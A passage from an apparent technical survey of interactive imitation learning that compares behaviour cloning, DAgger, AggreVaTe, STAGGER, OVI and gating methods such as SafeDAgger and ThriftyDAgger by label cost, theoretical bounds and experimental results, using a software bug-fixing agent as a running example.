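DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate, so a learner that counts only disagreements could learn to drive off the cliff.

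Their method, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures what an action eventually costs:

1. Choose a step t at random.
2. Let the learner act up to step t − 1.
3. Try an action at step t, which may be one that neither the learner nor the expert would choose.
4. Let the expert act from step t + 1 to the end, and record the total cost from step t onwards.
5. Add the state, the step number, the action and this cost to all the earlier data, and retrain the learner to choose actions with low expected cost.

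The recorded penalty is small for opening the wrong file and large for deleting the only copy of a file the task needs. The learner uses these penalties to learn which mistakes are most important to avoid, which it cannot learn from labels alone.

This information takes a lot of expert effort to collect. Each episode gives one data point, for one action, and the expert performs about half the episode on average to produce it. In the 100-step task, 5,000 data points would require 5,000 episodes and about 250,000 expert actions. To compare several actions in the same state, the expert has to complete the episode separately after each one. Ross and Bagnell accept that DAgger is often more practical for this reason, and suggest using it first to get a reasonable policy, then refining that policy with AggreVaTe. If the expert can state the eventual cost without acting, as a program sometimes can,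 this drawback mostly disappears.

AggreVaTe can also train a learner to make bad choices when the learner is much weaker than its expert. It scores each action by how well the expert does when finishing the task from there, but in use the learner has to finish the task itself. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safer road to the same place. The short road scores better because the expert drives well, so the learner takes it and falls off because it cannot drive as precisely.

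### When shared control is worth the expert's time

Changing the policy gradually can prevent instability. When Ross and colleagues ran SEARN on Super Mario Bros. with the new classifier's share set to 1, so that each new policy completely replaced the last, learning was unstable. A share of 0.4 gave the best result. But in handwriting recognition, a share of 1 worked about as well as the best setting, 0.8, and a share of 0.1 did significantly worse. A wrong letter barely changes the next input, so a sudden change of policy does little harm there and a slow handover just delays learning.

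DAgger did better than SEARN at every share tried in Super Mario Bros. and matched SEARN's best result on handwriting. Both methods can stabilize learning, SEARN by mixing policies and DAgger by training on old and new data together. DAgger also returns a single policy, and these experiments give little reason to prefer mixing.

A returned mixture also has to keep its weak policies. Suppose 20 policies have success rates rising evenly from 20% to 80%. Choosing one at random for each episode gives a success rate of 50%, although the last policy alone would reach 80%. The mixture is useful when nobody can tell which policy is best, or when performance swings from round to round as in Cheng and Boots' example. Otherwise, it performs worse than the best policy already trained on the expert's labels.

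With continuous actions, such as steering angles, a weighted average of the policies' outputs can replace the random draw. *Smooth Imitation Learning for Online Sequence Prediction* (2016) describes a fully deterministic method that converges stably and adapts the size of each update as it learns. *Smooth Imitation Learning* (2020), a summary of the approach, argues that deterministic policies are strictly better in this setting because smooth behaviour is critical. Averaging does not work for a software agent, because actions such as opening a file and running a test cannot be averaged.

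Sharing control during data collection places a demand on the expert that the label count doesn't measure. She can label a finished episode at any time and take breaks, but if control can pass to her at random at any step, she has to be available while the agent runs. At β = 0.05, she must step in about five times per episode at unpredictable moments. Randomly choosing who has control once per episode avoids these interruptions, because she performs some episodes completely and labels the others afterwards, which in effect divides her time between demonstrations and on-policy labels.

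When labels are limited, it makes sense to begin with demonstrations and then let the learner act alone. If the learner still gets stuck in its early episodes, a short period of shared control may help, as long as most of the labels still come from episodes in which the learner acts alone.

The table compares the methods. The numbers of rounds come from the theory and, apart from SEARN's, leave out constants.

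| Method | Who acts during data collection | What the expert provides | Rounds needed (H = 100) | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward training | Learned policies up to step t in round t | One action per episode, at step t | H (100) | One policy for each step |
| SEARN | A mixture drawn at each step, with a shrinking expert share | The cost of every action in every visited state | 2H³ ln H (9.2 million) | The mixture without the expert |
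| SMILe | A mixture drawn at each step, with a shrinking expert share | An action in every visited state | H² log H (46,000) | The mixture without the expert |
| DAgger | The learner, with the expert taking a share β_i | An action in every visited state | μH, ignoring logarithms (200 if μ = 2) | The best single policy |
| AggreVaTe | The learner up to a random step, then the expert after one trial action | The cost of one action per episode | Enough to make H × regret small | The best single policy |

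## Choosing between demonstrations and labels on the learner's own episodes

An expert can spend her time either giving more demonstrations of the task or labeling episodes that the learner has already run. Which is better depends mainly on whether the budget counts episodes or individual labels, and on whether the learner can represent the expert's policy.

### Cloning without the H² penalty

The H²ε bound comes from treating each step as a separate prediction. Foster and colleagues get a better result from the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models. For each action in a demonstration, this loss is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the learner gave that action. An action with p = 0.9 adds 0.1, and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum over an episode measures how unlikely the whole demonstration was under the learner's policy, so minimising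 it favours policies that reproduce complete episodes.

Let R be the largest total reward an episode can earn, n the number of demonstrations and B the number of policies the learner chooses from. If the expert is realizable and always gives the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R log(2B/δ) / n

where J now stands for expected total reward instead of cost. If every step can earn 1 point, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H. If the only reward is a single point for passing a test suite, R is 1 and the length of the episode drops out.

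A counting argument shows why the second factor of H disappears when all the candidate policies are deterministic. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at some point in 10% of the expert's episodes. It matches one demonstration with probability 0.9, and 100 demonstrations with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. In general, a policy that matches all n demonstrations probably disagrees with the expert in at most about log(B)/n of episodes, however long they are. Disagreements occur in as many of the learner's own episodes as the expert's, because both pass through the same states until the first disagreement. The learner loses at most R in each such episode, so its expected loss is at most about R log(B)/n. The full proof replaces the count with the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions over whole episodes differ, so it also covers learners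 that choose actions at random.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying episode length while keeping the total reward on the same scale. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. They did increase it in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings need a more complex expert. Each learner had the same network architecture as its expert, so these tests satisfied realizability by design.

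The guarantee is weaker for an expert who chooses actions at random, and the worst-case loss is of order R√(log(B)/n). With R = 100, log B = 5 and 1,000 demonstrations, that is 7.1, compared with 0.5 for a deterministic expert. In general, the same limit applies to interactive labels, so an expert's randomness is not in itself a reason to prefer them.

### One policy for every step, or one for each

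The log B in the bound can contain another factor of H. Suppose that H = 100 and the learner has about 150 candidate rules for choosing an action. If it uses the same rule at every step, log B is log 150, or about 5. If it picks a separate rule for each step, there are 150^100 combinations and log B is about 500.

Foster and colleagues also analyse a version of DAgger that uses log loss. Its bound adds up the logarithm of the number of choices at each step and multiplies the sum by μ/n. Leaving out constants and confidence terms, the bounds on lost reward are:

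| What the learner picks | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all 100 steps | 0.5 | 1 |
| A separate rule for each step | 50 | 1 |

Interaction greatly reduces the number of episodes needed when nothing the learner finds out about one step applies to another. Rajaraman and colleagues showed this for tabular problems, in which the learner keeps a separate entry for every state at every step. The loss grows with H² for cloning and with μH for interactive learning, so interactive learning needs about H/μ times fewer episodes for the same accuracy, or 50 times fewer here.

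Most current learners, including language models, use the same parameters at every step. For these learners, the table gives no reason to choose a labeled episode over a demonstration if the two cost the same.

### Why more questions per episode may not help

A better interactive algorithm cannot close this gap in general. Foster and colleagues prove that, for any method and any number of episodes n, there is a problem on which the expected loss is at least a constant times H/n. This holds even with two states, two candidate policies and μ = 1.

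Their Theorem G.1 extends the result to learners that decide when to ask the expert questions. An episode counts as one query no matter how many questions the learner asks during it, and does not count if the learner asks none.

The proof uses a problem with m states. Each episode starts in one of them at random and stays there, whatever the learner does. For the software agent, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of project and each episode involves one of them. The expert takes the same action in every kind except possibly one, where she always takes a different action. The learner has to find out whether there is an exception and, if so, which kind it is.

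Asking 100 times in one episode produces the same answer 100 times. The learner can check a particular kind of project only by asking during an episode that starts with that kind, and it cannot influence where an episode starts. If it asks in no more than m/56 episodes on average (about 18 here), most kinds remain unchecked. For at least one version of the problem, its expected loss is then at least H/(8m), or 0.0125 for H = 100. The loss is small because each kind comes up only once in 1,000 episodes. The constants are loose, but the result rules out an improvement of more than a logarithmic factor over cloning with as many demonstrations as the learner made queries.

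This problem has no distribution shift, because a wrong action loses reward but doesn't lead to an unfamiliar state. The theorem therefore shows that rare situations take many episodes to find, whether the expert or the learner is acting. It doesn't establish how much interaction helps in a particular task where mistakes do lead to unfamiliar states.

It also depends on measuring the budget in episodes rather than labels. In the proof's example, one label reveals as much as all 100 labels in an episode. If the budget counted labels, a learner could get the same information with a hundredth of the labels that full demonstrations need.

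### When each label has a price

STAGGER, short for state-wise DAgger, takes advantage of this. Li and Zhang designed it to ask for a single label per episode:

1. Run the current policy for one episode.
2. Pick one of the H steps at random and ask the expert what she would do there.
3. Update the policy with her answer, and start again.

After N labels, the method returns a mixture that picks one of the N policies at random at the start of each episode. If the expert is deterministic and realizable, its expected loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

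μH (log B + 2 log(1/δ)) / N

When the expert gives one label per round, the learner can use each label to improve its policy before requesting the next. Waiting for a whole episode of labels before updating multiplies the number of labels needed by the episode length, H, in the worst case.

To compare the two methods, take H = R = 50, μ = 2, log B = 20 and a cost ratio C of 3. A budget of 10,000 units covers 200 demonstrations or 3,333 labels on single states. Leaving out constants and confidence terms, the bounds are:

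- behaviour cloning: R log(B)/n = 50 × 20 / 200 = 5
- STAGGER: μH log(B)/N = 2 × 50 × 20 / 3,333 = 0.6

The ratio of STAGGER's bound to the other is Cμ/R, so STAGGER has the smaller bound when C is below R/μ, which is 25 here. H, log B and the size of the budget cancel out.

Both figures are upper bounds on the loss, so a smaller figure doesn't prove a smaller loss on a given task. They are also sensitive to omitted terms. With the constants restored and δ set to 0.05, the bounds become 47 and 0.8, and a loss of 47 would be nearly all the reward. The counting argument gives a much smaller constant for deterministic policies, so part of the gap between the bounds is due to a looser proof for cloning.

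A high recovery cost μ can reverse the comparison. If one action can ruin the whole episode, μ is 50 and STAGGER's bound rises to 15, three times that for cloning. For tasks that either pass or fail, R is 1 and μ is the most that one wrong action can lower the expert's chance of success if she takes over afterwards. If that drop is 10 percentage points, R/μ is 10. But if a single action can turn certain success into certain failure, R/μ is 1 and labels have no advantage at any C above 1.

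C may be much higher than 3 when the expert labels isolated states. In a 50-step episode, a randomly chosen step has about 25 steps before it. If reading a step takes half as long as performing one, the expert spends the equivalent of about 12 steps reading before she gives a label, so C is about 13. STAGGER's bound is then 2.6, which is still better than 5, but the advantage has shrunk from a factor of eight to a factor of two.

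Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator, with neural networks as the experts. On several tasks, STAGGER performed as well as cloning or better while using half as many labels. The gains were smaller for Ant and Hopper, which were easier to learn, and larger for Walker, where interaction may still be worthwhile at C = 3.

The comparison favours STAGGER, which matters when episodes are slow to run. Each episode had 1,000 steps, but the label budget for some robots was only 400. For those robots, cloning trained on less than half of one demonstration, while STAGGER trained on single states from 400 separate episodes. Consecutive states from one episode resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of scattered states. STAGGER also had to run those 400 episodes, and the analysis does not count the work of running the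 learner. That is reasonable in a simulator but less so for an agent whose episodes each take an hour of computing.

### Demonstrations first, then labels

WARM-STAGGER combines the two kinds of data. It starts with some demonstrations, rules out every policy that disagrees with any of them, and then runs STAGGER on the policies that remain. Its loss is at most a constant times the smaller of

R log(B̃/δ) / n and μH log(B_bc/δ) / N

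where B_bc is the number of policies left after the demonstrations. If they reduce log B from 20 to 10, the labels needed for a given bound fall by about half. B̃ counts the policies that the learner could assemble by switching between candidates from step to step. It can be as large as B^H, so the first expression may be up to H times worse than the bound for cloning alone. Li and Zhang conjecture that this is a weakness of the proof.

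They also construct a problem in which combining the two kinds of data works far better than using either alone. An agent walks along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action makes it fall with no way back. Occasionally, it lands on a safe slope by chance. The right action there returns it to the edge, while a wrong one takes it to a rest area. The rest area is harmless, but an agent that doesn't know the way out stays there until the episode ends.

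The expert never enters the rest area, so no demonstration shows how to leave it. Behaviour cloning therefore fails unless it has enough demonstrations that the learner never makes a mistake on the slope. STAGGER fails because its early policies fall off the cliff almost immediately, so most randomly chosen steps come after the fall, where labels are useless. With a few demonstrations of the edge, the learner survives long enough to reach the rest area, where one label shows it how to leave.

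In a version of this problem with S states, cloning still loses an amount proportional to H after a number of demonstrations proportional to S, and STAGGER still loses as much after a number of labels proportional to HS. WARM-STAGGER matches the expert with a constant number of labels and about S/H demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Li and Zhang simulated a similar problem with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps per episode. Starting with 800 state-action pairs, or eight demonstrations, made WARM-STAGGER much more efficient than either alternative. Two demonstrations were not enough because their 200 pairs included some on the slope and so could not cover all 200 edge states. The learner had to explore the rest of the edge itself.

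An agent that can delete files can also make a mistake it can't recover from. Demonstrations don't lower μ, but they reduce the number of early episodes that end in such a mistake and leave the expert nothing more to label.

The results on simulated robots are less dramatic. Li and Zhang gave WARM-STAGGER 1/8, 1/4 or 1/2 of the budget as demonstrations, and ran cloning and STAGGER with the full budget. For Hopper, a quarter share meant 100 pairs from the expert's own walking and 300 labels. At C = 1, all three shares did about as well as STAGGER, and WARM-STAGGER did better on Ant. At C = 2, a well-chosen share gave the best results across the four tasks. Someone with a single budget can't count on that gain, because she has to choose the share before seeing any results. The results at C = 1, however, suggest that the exact share matters little.

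### Learners that cannot copy the expert

All these guarantees require that the learner can represent the expert's policy. When it can't, interaction can help even if the budget counts episodes. Foster and colleagues give an example with two steps and N possible first actions. Half of the first actions lead straight to the reward, and the expert picks one of those at random. The others lead to a state in which one of two responses still earns the reward.

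Cloning has to learn which half of the actions the expert uses, which takes a number of demonstrations proportional to N. A learner that can ask for labels doesn't need to know which actions those are. It picks any first action, lands in the unfavourable state half the time, and asks the expert for the right response there. Seven episodes give it a 99% chance of reaching that state at least once, whatever N is. The example is admittedly contrived, but it shows that copying the expert and getting the same result are separate skills, which cloning treats as one.

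DAgger doesn't exploit every such opportunity. In another of their examples, the expert's action in one particular state would reveal her whole policy, but neither she nor any candidate policy ever visits that state. A method that deliberately visits it needs only about five episodes for 99% confidence. DAgger runs only policies that imitate the expert, so it never reaches the state and does no better than cloning.

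Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, develop the idea into a general method. Many of an expert's choices are arbitrary. For example, she may run the tests before or after reading the documentation, and a small model trained to predict the order will waste capacity on a choice that makes no difference. Her value function, which gives the expected reward from each action if she takes over afterwards, may be easier to represent.

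Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), doesn't require the expert to state these values. Like forward training, it learns a policy for one step of the task at a time:

1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, and ask the expert for her action in the states they reach.
2. Among the candidate value functions, find the one that makes her actions look most superior to the learner's.
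3. Make the actions that score well under that function more likely.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same labels, average the resulting policies, and move on to the next step of the task.

If the learner does well under the least favourable candidate value function, it also does well under the true one, as long as the true one is among the candidates. The number of labels in the guarantee depends on how many candidates there are, not on how complicated the expert's policy is. But it also grows with H⁵R⁴/ε⁴, where ε is now the acceptable loss, and that factor alone is 10^14 for a pass-or-fail task with 100 steps and an acceptable loss of 0.1. A variant needs fewer labels, with a factor of H³R²/ε², or 10^8 for the same task.

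Viano and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone cannot produce the same benefit. They construct two-step problems in which the learner has to consider only two value functions, yet any method that uses only demonstrations needs a number of them proportional to the number of states divided by ε. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that aims for the expert's results without copying her exact choices may enter states that she avoids, which her demonstrations don't cover.

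In the experiments, the experts were networks with two layers of 64 neurons, trained on four standard control tasks. The learners had between 2 and 64 neurons per layer and received either 10 demonstrations or 10 rounds of labels on their own episodes. Cloning and DAgger both did well at 64 neurons per layer but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI did well even at the smallest size. A learner that is too small therefore needs more than on-policy labels and ordinary DAgger training. These tasks, which include balancing a pole on a cart, are far simpler than repairing software, and nobody has yet shown that OVI's advantage carries over.

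### A robot experiment with equal numbers of labels

Most comparisons between cloning and DAgger give DAgger more labels, so it is hard to tell whether the learner's states or the extra data produced the gain. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects. In its task, a robot arm pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target, and the arm often blocks the camera's view. The teacher is a program with access to every object in the simulator, while the learner receives only what the camera would show. At each step, both choose among 16 pushing motions.

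They trained on 2,097 simulated scenes and tested on 511 others, averaging over three training runs:

| Training data | Labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Learner's states only | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| DAgger after round 1 | 57,125 | 87.1% |
| DAgger after round 2 | 84,429 | 89.0% |
| DAgger after round 3 | 111,555 | 90.7% |
| Demonstrations only | 111,555 | 78.8% |

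With 111,555 labels each, DAgger led cloning by 11.9 percentage points. More demonstrations helped here, unlike in the kart experiment, but quadrupling them raised the success rate by only 12 points. The first round of DAgger raised it by 20 points with about 31,000 new labels.

Two further rounds nearly doubled the total number of labels and added 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from each round includes zero, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. Someone paying for labels could reasonably have stopped after the first round.

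The table also gives a rough limit on how much more an on-policy label could cost and still be worth buying. After round 1, DAgger had used 26,373 pairs from demonstrations and 30,752 labels on the learner's states, and it already outperformed cloning with 111,555 pairs. The two total costs are equal when C is about 2.8, so DAgger would have done better for less money at any lower C. The true limit is probably higher, because cloning was still 8 points behind.

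Cloning still does worse than DAgger in this experiment when episodes are counted instead of labels. DAgger used four episodes per scene, one for the demonstrations and one in each of the three rounds, for a total of 8,388. The larger set of demonstrations would have taken about 8,900 episodes at the same average length. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' results because the teacher acts on information that the learner lacks, so its policy is not realizable. The same is true of many human experts.

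The teacher was a program, and its labels contained more information than a person would normally provide. For every state, it gave a probability for each of the 16 motions, so the labels also showed which alternatives were nearly as good. A person who names one action provides much less information, and the success rates might rise more slowly with human labels. A person would also take longer to label states, whereas the program takes the same time wherever a state came from.

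### Adding mistakes to the demonstrations

Some methods reduce drift without any on-policy labels. In DART, the noise-adding method that Laskey and colleagues compared with DAgger, the robot carries out a randomly disturbed version of the expert's action, but the training data record the action she intended. She then has to correct the disturbance, so her demonstrations include recoveries she wouldn't otherwise have needed. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose, but DART disturbs the real system, so nobody has to calculate the effects of the disturbance.

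If noise replaces 3% of the actions in a 100-step task, each demonstration contains about three forced mistakes and the expert's response to each. Each state-action pair takes about as much effort to collect as in an ordinary demonstration, and the expert never has to read an unfamiliar episode before labeling it. DART is therefore attractive when C is high or when the expert can't return for several rounds.

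The weakness of injecting random noise is that it may not resemble the learner's own mistakes. A small steering error looks much the same whether noise or an imperfect policy caused it, but a random command in a software project is unlikely to resemble 29 turns of plausible but fruitless searching, and it might delete something important. Letting the current learner choose the replacement actions would make the mistakes more realistic. However, this is DAgger with a large expert share β, which again requires a trained learner during data collection.

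A learner can also practise in the environment without asking the expert anything more. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) presents a method that uses demonstrations to infer what the expert values and unlabeled episodes to learn how the environment responds. It also collects earlier results for tabular problems. When the total reward is at most 1, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the episode length H for cloning, and with √H for a method that also practises. At H = 100, practising therefore reduces the number of demonstrations tenfold, ignoring constant factors. The number of practice episodes in that result grows with the square of the number of states, so the reduction is realistic only where running episodes takes almost no time or money.

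## Choosing which states to send to the expert

STAGGER asks the expert about a random step, which is often one that the learner already gets right. A gate is a rule that tries to pick more useful states:

1. Give the state a score, without asking the expert.
2. Compare the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is above the threshold, ask the expert for a label or hand her control. Otherwise, let the learner continue.

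A gate that only requests labels can run after the episode, when every state has been recorded, but one that hands control to the expert must run during the episode. A single handover can require many expert actions. Most gates for robots hand over control, so fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean fewer labels.

### Predicting disagreement with the expert

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained two networks. One steers a simulated racing car from camera images, and the other predicts whether that steering will differ much from the expert's. The expert is a program that knows where the other cars are.

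SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict which states are unsafe. In the labeled states used to train it, a state counted as unsafe if the learner's steering differed from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, as it did in about 20% of the initial examples. During data collection, the expert drives whenever the second network predicts an unsafe state, and only those states are added to the training data.

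The SafeDAgger experiments used seven tracks for training and three others for testing. SafeDAgger received 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 new labels in three rounds. DAgger collected up to 390,000 states per round and received labels for a random selection of the same size as SafeDAgger's. SafeDAgger improved much faster, and its policy drove perfectly after the third round. However, the expert also took over during SafeDAgger's data collection, so the two methods chose from different sets of states. Some of the gain may come from the takeovers rather than the selection.

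The score's main weakness is that the gate's own predictions determine which corrections it receives. If the second network wrongly classifies a sharp bend as safe, the expert never labels that bend, and later training has no example to correct the prediction.

Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's guarantee if the threshold rises until the learner always drives. But the threshold also determines which states the expert labels, and once no state counts as unsafe, the expert labels nothing. Their argument accounts for the threshold's effect on who drives, but not its effect on the training data.

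### Fewer, longer takeovers

SafeDAgger's prediction can change from one step to the next, which may interrupt the expert repeatedly for a couple of actions at a time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure her total time as

L × (number of switches) + (number of expert actions)

where L is the time that one switch takes, counted in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches, and two takeovers of ten actions involve four. If L is 5, the first arrangement takes 120 units of time and the second takes 40, for the same 20 expert actions.

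LazyDAgger starts a takeover as SafeDAgger does but uses a second, lower threshold to end it. The expert keeps control until the learner's proposed action differs from hers by less than that threshold. Because she is already acting, the method can measure this difference instead of predicting it. The gap between the two thresholds prevents small fluctuations from switching control back and forth. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the expert's actions, as DART does.

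On three simulated robots with a trained policy as the expert, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger and performed at least as well. It didn't reduce the number of expert actions. On the Ant robot it used many more, so it saved expert time there only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

Hoque and colleagues also tested the gates, without further training, on a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded fabric with a person's help. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with LazyDAgger, 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger and none without help. LazyDAgger used 21 switches and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger used 53 switches and 34 human actions, so LazyDAgger saved time if a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action. Both of LazyDAgger's thresholds had the same value here, so the improvement probably came from measuring the difference before returning control,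 not from a gap between the thresholds.

In both of LazyDAgger's failed trials, the gate never started a takeover, although the robot's action was far from the person's. A better rule for ending takeovers would not fix this. Choosing the thresholds also took repeated runs, and each run would take more of a human expert's time.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another kind of score measures disagreement among several copies of the learner, trained on the same data from different starting weights. The copies tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. For a steering angle, the score is the variance of their outputs, and for a software agent's choice of action, it could be the entropy of their votes. If five copies all choose to run the tests, the entropy is 0, and if three choose to run the tests and two to open a file, it is 0.67 nats.

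*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) calls this variance "doubt". Its method lets the learner act only when doubt is low and the learner's action is close to the expert's. The method makes data collection safer but was not designed to save labels, since checking the second condition requires the expert's action.

In a pendulum-balancing experiment, the learner was allowed to act in the same share of states under both rules. Under the doubt rule, these states were clustered around the labeled ones, while under the disagreement rule they were scattered and included dangerous states where the learner's action happened to match the expert's. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during data collection.

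An agent's doubt is a useful guide to danger only if dangerous states are unfamiliar to it. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails in bottlenecks, where even the expert has to pass close to failure. For example, an agent might have seen hundreds of code merges and still often get them wrong. Menda and colleagues also left open how to choose the doubt threshold, but Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) later derived one in *HG-DAgger* from the agent's doubt at the moments when people decided to take over.

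Training five or ten copies of a large model takes a lot of computation. *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) approximates an ensemble with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. It runs each state through one network 10 or 25 times, with different neurons off each time, and measures the variance of the outputs. After each round of episodes, the expert labels only the states with the highest variance. On HalfCheetah, a policy trained with labels for 10% of the states earned about the same reward as one trained with labels for all of them, though neither matched the expert. The learner still has to run as many episodes as in DAgger.

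### Novelty and risk of failure

Disagreement with the expert can be harmless when a robot moves its gripper through open space but ruinous when it is about to grasp something. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combine two scores. Novelty is the variance within an ensemble. Risk is

1 − Q(state, learner's action)

where Q estimates the probability that the learner will reach the goal if it carries on alone, with later success counting for less. They train Q on recorded steps from both the expert and the learner. Its target is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere it is slightly less than the estimate for the next state. The expert takes over if either score passes its threshold.

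For the bug-fixing agent, a similar estimate could come from whether past episodes passed the test suite, without any expert labels.

In ThriftyDAgger's main test, a simulated robot picks up a ring and places it over a cylinder. Each learner began with 30 human demonstrations. The table gives averages for successful training episodes and the success rate of the final policy acting alone. HG-DAgger lets a person decide when to take over.

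| Gate | Takeovers per episode | Expert actions per episode | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57% |
| Novelty only | 1.0 | 7.8 | 49% |
| Risk only | 0.8 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy with few interruptions, but it used more than twice as many expert actions per successful episode as SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger or HG-DAgger. Those extra labels may partly explain its lead. The novelty score achieved twice SafeDAgger's success rate with less than half as many expert actions per successful episode.

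Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once while playing a memory game. ThriftyDAgger averaged 9.2 completed tasks, against 5.1 for the next best methods, and required fewer human actions than any of them.

A label may not help even when the risk score is high. For example, after the agent has deleted the only copy of a file it needs, both the agent and the expert have almost no chance of success. For web agents, *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses past results to estimate whether the teacher could solve a task that the learner has failed.

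### Adjusting the gate to the expert's answers

SafeDAgger and the ensemble methods wait until the next round of training to use new labels. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, update the gate during the episode instead. Their method, ConformalDAgger, uses conformal prediction, a technique for putting intervals with a chosen error rate around a model's predictions. For a single number such as a steering angle, the interval runs from the learner's action minus w to its action plus w. Whenever the expert gives a label, the width changes:

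new w = w + (γ/p)(miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, γ sets the size of the change, and p is the probability of receiving a label at that step. With α = 0.1, a miss widens the interval by 0.9γ/p and a hit narrows it by 0.1γ/p. If p is constant, the width is stable when one label in ten is a miss. Dividing by p gives more weight to labels from steps where labels are less likely. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide.

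In one simulated task, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and the expert changed the goal partway through training. The expert's share of the steps rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, while it stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger learned the new goal faster as a result. When the expert kept the same goal, the two methods performed similarly and used a similar amount of expert help.

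The interval's width depends on the expert's recent answers, not on the current state. ConformalDAgger is therefore better at detecting that the expert has changed than at ranking 10,000 recorded states. If a team revises its coding rules halfway through a labeling project, a run of expert labels outside the interval would show that the learner's policy is out of date.

This alarm works only if the expert keeps providing labels while the interval is narrow. In the experiments, the expert intervened at random on 20% of steps, regardless of the gate's output.

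The researchers also tested ConformalDAgger on a robot arm with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Such a policy can produce different actions in the same state, so their EnsembleDAgger baseline used the variance of three samples from one policy instead of training several networks. When the person switched from wiping a whiteboard in a straight line to wiping in a zigzag, requests from this baseline increased only slightly, while ConformalDAgger's increased much more. A policy that has learned to wipe in a straight line may keep doing so consistently, so its samples may vary little even after the expert's preference changes. The same problem could affect a gate that measures how often actions sampled from a language model differ.

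### Setting the threshold from a budget

The learner can send a fraction q of states to the expert by setting the threshold at the (1 − q) quantile of recent scores, the value that a fraction q of them exceed. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds for starting takeovers this way. With 10,000 visited states and 500 labels, q is 0.05 and the threshold is the 95th percentile. If all 10,000 states are already recorded, the expert can label the 500 with the highest scores, and no threshold is needed.

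A gate that selects states during an episode must set its threshold from earlier scores, but retraining changes the scores. Suppose the earlier scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.10, which puts the 95th percentile at 0.30. The table shows what happens over the next 10,000 states if the threshold stays at 0.30.

| Mean score after retraining | States above 0.30 | Result |
|---|---|---|
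| 0.06, because the copies agree more | 0.7% | The expert labels only 68 states |
| 0.10 | 5% | The expert labels 500 states |
| 0.15, because the learner reaches unfamiliar states | 13.6% | The 500 labels run out after about 3,700 states |

In the last case, the remaining 6,300 states get no labels, however high they score.

One remedy is to run the new policy for a few episodes before requesting labels, and to set the threshold from how much the networks disagree in those episodes. Rescoring the states that the expert has already labeled doesn't work, because the new networks trained on those states and mostly agree on them, which makes the threshold too low.

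A gate can also adjust its threshold after every state, raising it by η(1 − q) after a request and lowering it by ηq otherwise, where q is the target request rate and η is a small step size. With q = 0.05, one request raises the threshold as much as 19 states without a request lower it, so the request rate settles near 5%. ConformalDAgger uses the same kind of update, but this version counts requests instead of misses and needs no labels.

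Combining two scores can double the number of requests. ThriftyDAgger had a target of 1%, but novelty triggered a takeover at 1.15% of steps and risk at another 0.79%, for a total of nearly 2%. Giving each score half of the overall target q keeps the expected total at or below q.

Takeovers require a further correction because each one uses several expert actions. If takeovers last ten steps on average, 500 expert actions cover only 50 requests, so q should be 0.005. In ThriftyDAgger's ring task, the expert performed 42% of the actions in successful training episodes, even though the target rate for requests was 1%.

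### How gates fail

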